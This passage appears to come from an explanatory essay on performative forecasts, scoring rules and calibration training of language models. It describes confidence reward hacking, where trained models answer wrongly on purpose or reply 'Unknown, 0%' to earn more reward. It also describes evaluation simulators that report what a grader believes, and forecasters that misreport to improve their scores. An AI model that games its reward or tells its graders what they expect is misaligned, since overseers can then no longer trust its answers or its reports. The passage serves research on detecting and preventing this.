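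Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if the forecast stayed hidden, the trained network forecasts 6. If people read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would come true. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts.

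So "6" accurately estimates what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but not what will actually happen. Which estimate a user wants depends on the purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want forecasts that lead someone to prevent the predicted harm. A counterfactual estimate works well as such a warning, but it doesn't tell depositors how safe the bank is now that everyone has read the forecast.

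The design also needs a way to check the hidden answers. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides the answer only in the world model the system uses for planning.

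Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. People do read these answers, so the oracle can still affect the event. The design works best for questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. It works worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, as with the bank for which a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists performativity among the fundamental issues with oracles, and adds that advice from an AI with no awareness of its situation could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

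### Auditing the forecaster

Hiding answers is awkward when a forecast is meant to inform the public. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) proposes auditing forecasters instead and penalizing them for misreporting. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability starts at some value and then moves part of the way towards the forecaster's report. If it starts at 0.6 and moves halfway, a report of *r* leads to a probability of 0.3 + 0.5*r*, as in the bank example.

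Suppose the chance that an audit catches the forecaster is the squared distance between the report and 0.6, and the fine is *c*, in the same units as the Brier penalty. If the fine is large enough to keep the best report below 1, that report is 0.6 + 0.05/*c*. A fine of 0.5 brings it down to 0.7, and a fine of 5 brings it down to 0.61. No finite fine makes it exactly 0.6, and Chan proves the corresponding result for every strictly proper rule. Replacing the scoring rule with a fixed salary and keeping the fine does make it exactly 0.6, because the forecaster then cares only about avoiding the fine.

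But this relies on the auditor already having some idea of the right answer, since the model's premise is that larger misreports are easier to catch. Chan admits that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

Another problem is that the audit rewards reports that match the probability *before* the forecast. In the drift model, that probability is the fixed point, meaning the forecast that stays accurate once published, but this isn't true in general. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home. If the candidate's chance is 0.9 and the forecaster says so, it falls to about 0.64. Only a forecast of about 0.78 would be accurate after publication. An auditor who insists on 0.9 gets an honest report of the forecaster's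 prior credence, but that report is misleading as a forecast of the election.

### Forecasting what would follow from each decision

Often a forecast affects an event only by affecting what somebody decides. In those cases, Boeken and colleagues would have the forecaster give one probability for each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without social distancing and few cases with it. Both statements are correct when policymakers choose distancing, even though no single forecast of the number of cases could have been.

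The separate forecasts stay accurate because, given the decision, what the forecaster said makes no further difference to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables can affect which, an accurate forecast is guaranteed exactly when this condition holds. They concede that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. Separate forecasts also help less when the event being forecast is the public's reaction. One can forecast whether the bank will survive if half its customers withdraw their money, but the newspaper's readers wanted to know whether the customers will withdraw it.

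A forecaster may have reason to misreport a conditional forecast even when an accurate one exists. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example like this one. A manager wants to choose whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. The first has a 0.5 chance of success and the second 0.25. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose the first and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If she instead puts the first project at 0.2, the manager chooses the second, which is more predictable, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Her lie about the first project goes undetected because nobody tries it.

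Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of misreporting in general, and offer two ways around it. One is to reward the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires the decision-maker to choose the best option according to the forecast, specify what she wants, and know a minimum gap in value between her options. She needs to know the gap so that she can keep the bonus small enough that it never outweighs the benefit of a better decision.

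The other option is to stop rewarding predictability. In the bank example, this would mean estimating *p*(1 − *p*) from the outcomes and subtracting it from the score, leaving only (*r* − *p*)². A report of 1 would then receive a penalty of 0.04, and a report of 0.6 would receive none. The estimate needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and, for conditional forecasts, at least two for each decision. These could come from two hundred similar branches, but not from a single bank facing a single possible run.

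### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the same advantage by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making the event more predictable improves the accuracy of all the forecasters, so it doesn't raise any of their scores.

Suppose both forecasters put the first of the two projects at 0.2. The manager chooses the second, and each forecaster scores 0. If one of them switches to the truth, the manager chooses the first project, because under one of Hudson's decision rules she believes the most favourable forecast for each project. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so telling the truth gains 0.09. Hudson proves that with this arrangement, in every equilibrium, the manager picks the project she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all forecasters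 report honestly about it. They may still be somewhat inaccurate about the projects she doesn't choose.

Hudson's theorems are about conditional forecasts, but the idea also works in the bank example. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two AIs' reports and scores each relative to the other. If one reports 1 and the other 0.6, the average is 0.8 and a run has a probability of 0.7. The exaggerating AI has an expected penalty of 0.30, and the other has one of 0.22. With these numbers, 0.6 is the best report whatever the other AI reports.

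The proofs make the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the method on neural networks in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training let each network exploit its effect on the decision. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. In one version, the competing forecasts came from the same network with random parts switched off, so they could disagree. This suggests that the method tolerates some disagreement, but nobody knows yet whether it would work with real forecasts, where one AI may know more than another.

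### May one adopt a credence because it will be accurate?

In the bank example, the AI's report can differ from its credence. If it reports that a run has a probability of 1, it should believe the probability is 0.8, so it misreports its credence without believing anything inaccurate. Philosophers have discussed a harder kind of case, in which the credence itself changes the event.

In a 2013 example from Hilary Greaves, a man at the edge of a chasm wonders whether he can jump across. Confidence helps him, so that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is then a fixed point, meaning that if he adopts it, it will match his chance. If he wants the lowest expected Brier penalty, he should be certain that he'll make it or certain that he won't, because either belief would be perfectly accurate. Perhaps there is nothing wrong with choosing confidence here,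 since no evidence counts against it.

Another of her examples is harder to accept. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − *x*/2 of coming out. If Emily is certain of what she sees, that chance is one half, so her best credence for each of the ten is 0.5 and her total expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can be certain of that too, so her total penalty is 1, all of it for being wrong about the child in front of her. She would therefore be more accurate overall if she denied what she can plainly see.

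Greaves considers several theories of how to choose credences for the sake of accuracy, modelled on evidential and causal decision theory. A version of the causal theory handles most of her examples well, but she finds that none of the theories gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

Michael Caie, also in 2013, used a proposition that is true exactly when a certain person's credence in it is below 0.5. It has the same structure as the event for which no report is accurate. If her credences in the proposition and its denial must add up to 1, she gets the lowest total penalty, 0.5, by giving 0.5 to each. But a credence of 0.5 makes the proposition false, so she could halve the penalty by keeping 0.5 in the proposition and putting 1 on its denial. Her credences would then add up to 1.5. If rational credences are simply the most accurate ones available, she should therefore violate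 the laws of probability.

One reply is that credences should fit the world, so we should judge a credence against the facts or chances as they are when someone has it, and give it no credit for changing them. On this view, Emily should believe that there is a child in front of her. Performative stability takes the same approach, holding the event fixed while comparing reports. Other philosophers argue that the best ways of scoring a whole body of beliefs don't reward some of these trades.

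The first reply seems right about Emily. Her gain in accuracy comes from changing what the other children do, and it gives her no reason to doubt what she sees. But the reply doesn't help with Caie's proposition, where every credence fits badly once the person has it. It also leaves the man at the chasm free to adopt any credence, because each one fits the chance it produces. If he picks confidence, it is because he wants to get across. A forecaster who has to choose between accurate reports of 0.1 and 0.9 is in the same position, except that the consequences fall on the bank and its customers.

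## What does rewarding stated probabilities change in a model?

Rewarding a model's forecasts in training changes the model, whereas publishing a forecast can change the event without changing the forecaster. The model is also usually forecasting whether its own answer is correct, and it can always make that answer wrong.

### Answers, credences and numbers

Suppose a model writes "90%" beside its answers about rivers, and 60% of those answers are correct. Training could close the gap in three ways. The model could learn more geography, until 90% of its answers are correct. If its credence was 0.9, that credence could fall to 0.6 while its answers stay the same. If its credence was already 0.6, it could learn to write "60%" instead. Each change would bring the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, so we can't tell from a lower ECE whether the answers, the credences or the mapping from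 credences to numbers has changed.

In one case, the published figures suggest why calibration improved. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. In the version rewarded only for correct answers, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the AUROC of its stated credences was 0.50, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and its ECE matched its share of wrong answers. Both results are what we would expect if the model stated close to 100% every time. Its calibration improved because it got more answers right.

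A number that a model gave before training therefore describes a different model from the trained one. If the old model was right 60% of the time when it wrote "90%", the new one may be right more often, or may write "90%" in different circumstances. Even a short period of training can change calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models on example answers for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and checked them after each. Its measure of calibration dropped by as much as 0.290 points between consecutive epochs, and which confidence score was best calibrated could depend on the number of epochs. Calibration therefore needs to be checked again for each new version of a model.

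### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Damani and colleagues designed a reward to improve both accuracy and calibration. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated credence. A model that writes "70%" receives 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if correct and −0.49 if wrong.

If the answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states *q*, then

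expected reward = *p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best to report *q* = *p*, and this honest report earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. If the Loire has a probability of 0.7 and the Rhône 0.2, an honest report earns 0.49 for answering the Loire and 0.04 for answering the Rhône.

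Training can change the stated probabilities even if the model doesn't represent this formula. The training method samples several replies to each question and makes the replies that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when it is in a particular internal state. Writing "90%" on these questions gets an average score of 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, and writing "60%" gets 0.36. Training will gradually make the model more likely to write "60%", even if its answers and whatever credence lies behind them stay the same.

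With this reward, accuracy on the two-paragraph questions was 62.1%, about as high as with the correctness-only reward, and the ECE fell to 0.03. The improvement carried over only in part to six other datasets, where the ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after correctness-only training.

The reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the new reward to skip that analysis, its ECE was only 0.09. This model's credences were also more coherent. On the training task, its credences in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 1, though on unfamiliar tasks they still added up to more than 1.

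### When a wrong answer earns more

The bank forecaster could lower its Brier penalty by making a run more predictable. A model that forecasts its own success can do this more easily, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and writing "0%". If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, that answer would receive no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of success, stated as 70%, would receive an expected penalty of 0.21. Damani and colleagues add a point for correctness, which removes this incentive, but some other ways of combining a correctness reward with a proper scoring rule do not.

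Suppose the reward is 1 for correctness plus the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of *q* if the answer is correct and of 1 − *q* if it is wrong. At *p* = 0.3, an honest attempt earns on average

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under three reward functions. Under all three, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated credence near zero earns 0 or as close to 0 as one likes.

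| Chance of success | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, honest effort earns more reward than deliberate failure only if the chance of success is above about 0.65. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5. In both cases, a model that starts with no chance of success initially loses reward as it improves.

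Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this problem confidence reward hacking. The model answers wrongly on purpose, or abstains, because stating a low credence in a failed answer gets more reward than an honest attempt. This can happen without the model planning it, because training makes a reply like "Unknown, 0%" more probable if it appears among the sampled replies and scores better than the real attempts.

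Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated credence *c*: *f*(*c*) for a correct answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. They call the reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: a higher stated credence earns more if the answer is correct and less if it is wrong.
- Proper scoring: whatever the chance of success, only the honest number gives the highest expected reward.
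- Best effort: if the model reports honestly, its expected reward rises with its chance of success.

A weaker version allows ties. Rewarding only correctness meets it, because the stated credence then doesn't affect the reward and the model gains nothing by failing.

Their main theorem turns the weaker definition into a direct test of the two functions. When the stated credence rises slightly from *c*, the gain in reward for a correct answer and the loss for a wrong one must be in the ratio 1 − *c* to *c*. At 0.8, for example, a small increase must lower the reward for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the reward for a correct one. Neither the gain nor the loss may be negative. At the lowest possible stated credence, the reward for a correct answer must be at least as high as for a wrong one.

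The last requirement rules out hacking. As the stated credence rises, the reward for a correct answer can't fall and the reward for a wrong one can't rise, so if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a stated credence of 0, it does so at every credence. Damani and colleagues' reward only just meets this requirement, because both answers earn 0 at a stated credence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks it, because a correct answer at 0 then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score doesn't meet it either, because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as the stated credence approaches 0, and no fixed bonus for correctness can make up for that.

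A hackable reward lets the model, in effect, bet against its own answer and then win by answering wrongly on purpose, just as the woman in Spohn's example could guarantee that she won a bet about her own evening. Under a non-hackable reward, a wrong answer never earns the model more than a right one.

### Does hacking happen in training?

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models with these and other rewards. They ran the full set of experiments on Qwen 2.5, which has 3 billion parameters. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are sets of maths problems. HotpotQA questions come with source texts that the model has to combine. In the modified version, the researchers removed two of these texts at random, so some questions lacked the facts needed to answer them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

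| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 95.4 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness − Brier | 95.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 95.3 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
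| Correctness + log score | 93.9 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |

When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With a point for correctness added, the two hackable rewards still eliminated accuracy on DeepMath. On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled Brier penalty kept 84% of its accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones. By the end of some training runs, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

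The theory predicts a model's incentive to hack better than it predicts whether the model will hack. The model got only about a third of the hard BigMath problems right, well below both thresholds, yet it lost little accuracy there. It may nearly always solve some of these problems and almost never solve the others, and in either case it has little to gain from failing. It may also never have discovered this strategy during training. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs. Results for the other two models, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), mostly fitted the theory, but these experiments don't show how often hacking would occur in much larger models.

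Shrinking the logarithmic score to about 0.19 of its size prevented visible hacking. The reward is then non-hackable when the chance of success is above 1/203, and limiting stated credences to values above 1/203 covers the remaining cases.

Accuracy can fall for reasons other than hacking. Training with the "Brier-log hybrid", a reward that Tan and colleagues prove to be non-hackable, cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. The incentive can't explain that drop, so something else in the training must have gone wrong. Hacking can also go unnoticed, because a model that learns to fail on a few hard questions while it improves on the rest may still gain in overall accuracy.

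A model's stated probability can be perfectly calibrated even when the model is hacking the reward. If it replies "Unknown, 0%", the 0% is accurate because the grader will mark the reply as wrong. But the user can't learn from this reply that the model would have had a 0.4 probability of being right if it had named a river.

### Penalties with a stated threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the model's choice of whether to answer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, so a model that scores well will guess.

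They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with credence *p* in its answer expects to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. A model that answers when its chance of success is above the threshold, and only then, has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. An auditor can check this by varying the threshold and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking for a probability.

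*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, so the stated stakes affected their behaviour. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored better by always abstaining. Newer models have since replaced all four.

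This test used finished models, and training a model to respect the threshold may be harder. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a reward with one fixed penalty teaches only one attitude to risk, and an earlier attempt to train with thresholds in the prompt failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a training method to fix this.

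The threshold scheme and the calibration rewards are closely related. Suppose a model has to state one number *c*, and the grader treats it as an instruction to answer at every threshold below *c* and abstain at every threshold above it. The reward is the weighted sum of the resulting points over all thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that this reward is non-hackable in at least the weaker sense for any choice of weights, as long as no weight is negative and the total is finite. If the weight at threshold *t* is 2(1 − *t*), a correct answer earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one earns −*c*², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Equal weights give the Brier-log hybrid.

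This also connects the rewards to the betting interpretation. When the model answers at threshold *t*, it is in effect buying a bet on its own answer at a price-to-stake ratio of *t*, and its stated credence is the highest ratio it accepts. The model cannot bet against its answer, so the scheme gives it no incentive to fail.

### Rewards that lean high or low

Two non-hackable rewards can still lead a model to state different probabilities, because they can penalize overstatement and understatement differently. If the chance of success is 0.7, stating either 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.04 under Damani and colleagues' reward. Under the Brier-log hybrid, stating 0.5 lowers it by about 0.05 and stating 0.9 lowers it by about 0.13. A model that can't judge its chances exactly therefore does better under the hybrid if it errs on the low side.

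Tan and colleagues designed a series of rewards that are increasingly strict on overconfidence. They measured bias as accuracy minus average stated credence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident, and the bias tended to rise as the rewards became stricter, as expected, across datasets and models. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many replies broke the required format. On BigMath, both Damani and colleagues' reward and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models.

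A developer may have good reasons to prefer one kind of error, but a user who reads "60%" usually doesn't know which reward the model was trained with. A model trained with a different reward might have written "70%" in the same state.

### Rewards learned from human ratings

Many questions have no answer key, so developers using reinforcement learning often score replies with a reward model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Those preferences can create a scoring rule for confidence even though nobody chooses one.

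Suppose raters add 0.1 to a reply's reward for confident wording if they notice no mistake, and subtract 0.4 if they do notice one. If they noticed every mistake, confident wording would raise the expected reward only when the model's chance of being correct was above 0.8. If they noticed only a quarter of the mistakes, the threshold would fall to 0.2, even though the raters' preferences hadn't changed, because a confident error that nobody notices gets the same bonus as a confident truth. In Tan and colleagues' terms, such a reward can violate interpretability, because confidence may raise the reward for wrong answers too.

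These numbers are invented, and the evidence that human ratings have this effect in practice is less direct. Kalai and colleagues' preprint reproduces an OpenAI figure in which GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Damani and colleagues cite two studies, one of them on training from human feedback, in which models that began well calibrated tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. Neither the figure, the summary of those studies, nor the higher calibration error of instruction-tuned models separates the effect of raters' liking for assured wording from the other effects of training.

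Damani and colleagues also mention a study in which models trained on human feedback stated credences that were better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Training can therefore harm the calibration of one measure of confidence more than that of another, so it is risky to conclude from either alone that the model's credence has changed.

### Does training change the credence or the report?

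If a model already contains good information about its chances of answering correctly before calibration training, but doesn't report it, the training may need to change only how that information is mapped to a stated probability. Several studies have used probes to look for such information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model prompts that asked only for an answer and never mentioned confidence. A probe of the model's activations predicted how often it would get each question right in repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80.

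Probes also tend to be better calibrated than the probabilities a model states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. When the model wrote 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe on one set of trivia questions, and the probe remained calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On maths problems, it could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

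That failure is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a probe's output. Researchers train a probe on answers they have labeled right or wrong, so its probability scale comes from those labels. The model's activations may contain only a signal that is stronger for some answers than for others. If so, the model has useful evidence about its accuracy, but a probe output of 0.6 need not be the model's credence.

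The meaning of a stated probability also depends on the training target. Suppose a model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, but answers with that level of agreement are correct only 60% of the time. A developer could train it to write "90%", which reports its consistency, or "60%", which reports its accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two kinds of target in GPT-4.1-mini. Because the model was overconfident, training it to report its consistency made the stated numbers overconfident too. This is a defect for someone deciding whether to trust the answer. But if consistency reflects the model's credence, the overconfident number reports that credence more faithfully, and training on accuracy teaches the model to correct for its own bias.

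*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that confidence had a correlation with accuracy of 0.04 before training, measured from written numbers, and 0.73 after, measured with a probe. The paper acknowledges this change of method, which may account for part of the increase.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared the same model before and after calibration training with a reformulated version of Damani and colleagues' reward. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely moved, from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at every position in a reply. These changed a lot at the digit that states the confidence and stayed almost the same throughout the reasoning before it.

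They also examined the activations at that digit. Before training, the model put most of its probability on high digits for both correct and wrong answers. After training, it gave low digits to many wrong answers. But how similar the activations for different questions were to one another hardly changed at any layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure the model already had.

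They trained another version to insert a marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a step. A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it, so using the marker gave a higher expected score when the chance of a correct answer was below about 0.57. This training changed the activations in the later layers much more than the other method did. How much calibration training changes a model's internal states may therefore depend on what the developer rewards, even when both methods reduce overconfident errors.

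These results suggest that rewarding stated probabilities changes the model's report rather than its credence, but they aren't conclusive. A comparison of overall geometry can miss a shift along a single direction among thousands, and a credence might be encoded along such a direction. Guo and colleagues also took the activations from the point where the model writes its number, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of a stored state earlier, just after the answer and before the request for confidence.

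A more decisive experiment would give the model the same questions and answers before and after training, and read its activations before any request for confidence. A probe fitted to the old version could then show whether the stored state had changed, as long as a second probe, fitted to the new version, ruled out that training had only moved the signal elsewhere in the activations. If the written numbers changed but the stored state did not, training would have altered how the model maps that state to a number. If both changed, the experimenter would still have to test whether the new state guides the model's decisions to answer or abstain, because a state that affects only the written numbers might be part of the report.

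## How should a model's probabilities about itself be read?

Calibration training needs an outcome to compare with the stated probability, such as whether the Loire is the longest river in France. But people also ask a model for probabilities about itself, such as how likely it is to delete a file without permission or to be conscious. A self-report evaluation takes a model's statements about itself as evidence of its states, abilities or dispositions. How much such an evaluation can establish depends on what could show those statements to be wrong.

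### Four kinds of self-report

| What the model estimates | Example | What could check the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether its answer is right | "How likely is it that your answer about the river is correct?" | An answer key |
| What it will do | "How likely are you to delete this file if the disk is full?" | Putting the model in that situation |
| What is happening inside it | "Is something making you think about bread?" | Sometimes, an experiment on its activations |
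| Whether it is conscious | "How likely is it that you are conscious?" | No agreed test |

Researchers can score a model's probabilities about its own answers and actions against what it does. For actions, they can check a single prediction, such as the chance that the model will delete a file in a given situation, by putting 100 copies in that situation and counting how many delete it. They can score reports about inner states only when they know the state independently, usually because they put it there. Nobody has a set of cases in which it is known whether a model is conscious, so nobody can check whether models that say "15%" are conscious 15% of the time.

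Good results on one kind of question don't carry over to other kinds. A model can learn from an answer key to give calibrated probabilities for answers about rivers without being able to report anything else about its internal states.

### Why reward may teach a model to satisfy its grader

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study what training can achieve when developers can't check some of the answers. They call a variable latent for the developers if the developers can't observe it directly. An AI may still know its value through better sensors or better inference. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable AI to report its beliefs honestly, including its beliefs about these variables.

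In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, the AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Both policies earn full reward in training. They differ only later, when the AI sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that reports the grader's opinion an evaluation simulator.

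The formal setup represents the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which, with extra nodes for the AI's decisions and rewards. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable being asked about. It is honest if the AI's own model of the world gives no other value a higher probability. An AI is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change in conditions. The reward depends only on what the developers can observe, and the grader accepts an answer if it matches the grader's own best guess.

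Friedl and colleagues first prove an encouraging result. If an AI is capable enough and its observations are sufficient to settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. The trouble comes from the grader's mistakes:

- If the grader makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. An honest AI would lose reward wherever the grader is wrong.
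- If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable on the training conditions.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, shows that such training can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't show that the training will produce dishonesty, and it gives no probability for either outcome. The theorem depends heavily on the indifference assumption, but real training methods may favour some policies over others that earn the same reward. Reporting what the code does could be easier to learn than modelling an engineer's blind spots, but it could also be harder.

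The proofs also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the AI is right about what it observes. The encouraging result and the one about learnable mistakes also assume that an answer affects only the reward, so they don't apply to forecasts that influence events.

A developer could avoid the theorem's conclusion with a grader that is right under all conditions, or with a way to choose between AIs that behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, but they don't offer a solution. Such feedback would need to reliably identify a belief inside the network, and Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for doing so are difficult to meet.

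The theorem concerns best guesses rather than credences, but a similar problem arises when developers score probabilities. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that some code is correct and has learned that the engineer catches only one bug in ten. The engineer will approve the code with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If the developers compute the Brier penalty from the engineer's verdicts, the model minimizes its expected penalty by writing "97%". It would also pass a calibration test based on the same verdicts.

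A model's developers can't directly observe its inner states either. Someone who grades answers to "How likely is it that you are conscious?" has no training example for which she knows the truth, so she can judge only whether an answer sounds reasonable. The assumption that she and the model share variables may also fail, because the model's picture of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to what she is asking about.

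### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A model could describe its own behaviour correctly using only what it has read about AI systems. To test whether it knows more than that, researchers compare it with an outsider that has the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes this comparison by having a model write a sentence and then judge whether the sampling temperature was high or low. Other models make the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. Any reader can notice the odd sentences that high temperatures produce, so the model's judgment counts as privileged access only if it is more accurate than the other models' judgments.

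*Looking Inward* (2024) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. The researchers fine-tuned both models on facts about the first model's behaviour, then had each predict properties of the first model's replies to hypothetical prompts on tasks that neither had seen in training. The first model's advantage suggests that it used information missing from the record of its behaviour.

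A model can predict its own replies without inspecting an inner state. If someone asks whether its reply to a certain prompt would begin with a vowel, it may work out the reply and check the first letter. Another model would have to work out that reply using different parameters. This ability is useful for forecasting a model's actions, but it doesn't show that the model can look up its credence and report it.

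A study closer to the case of stated credences had a negative result. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

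The survey also describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Similarly, people in classic psychology experiments confidently cited reasons that had not caused their choices. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Can a model detect a planted state?

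Researchers can create the inner state that a model is asked to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with concept injection, a form of activation steering, on models from Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs him. For example, he injected the concept "all caps" by steering a model with the difference between its activations on text in capital letters and on a control prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

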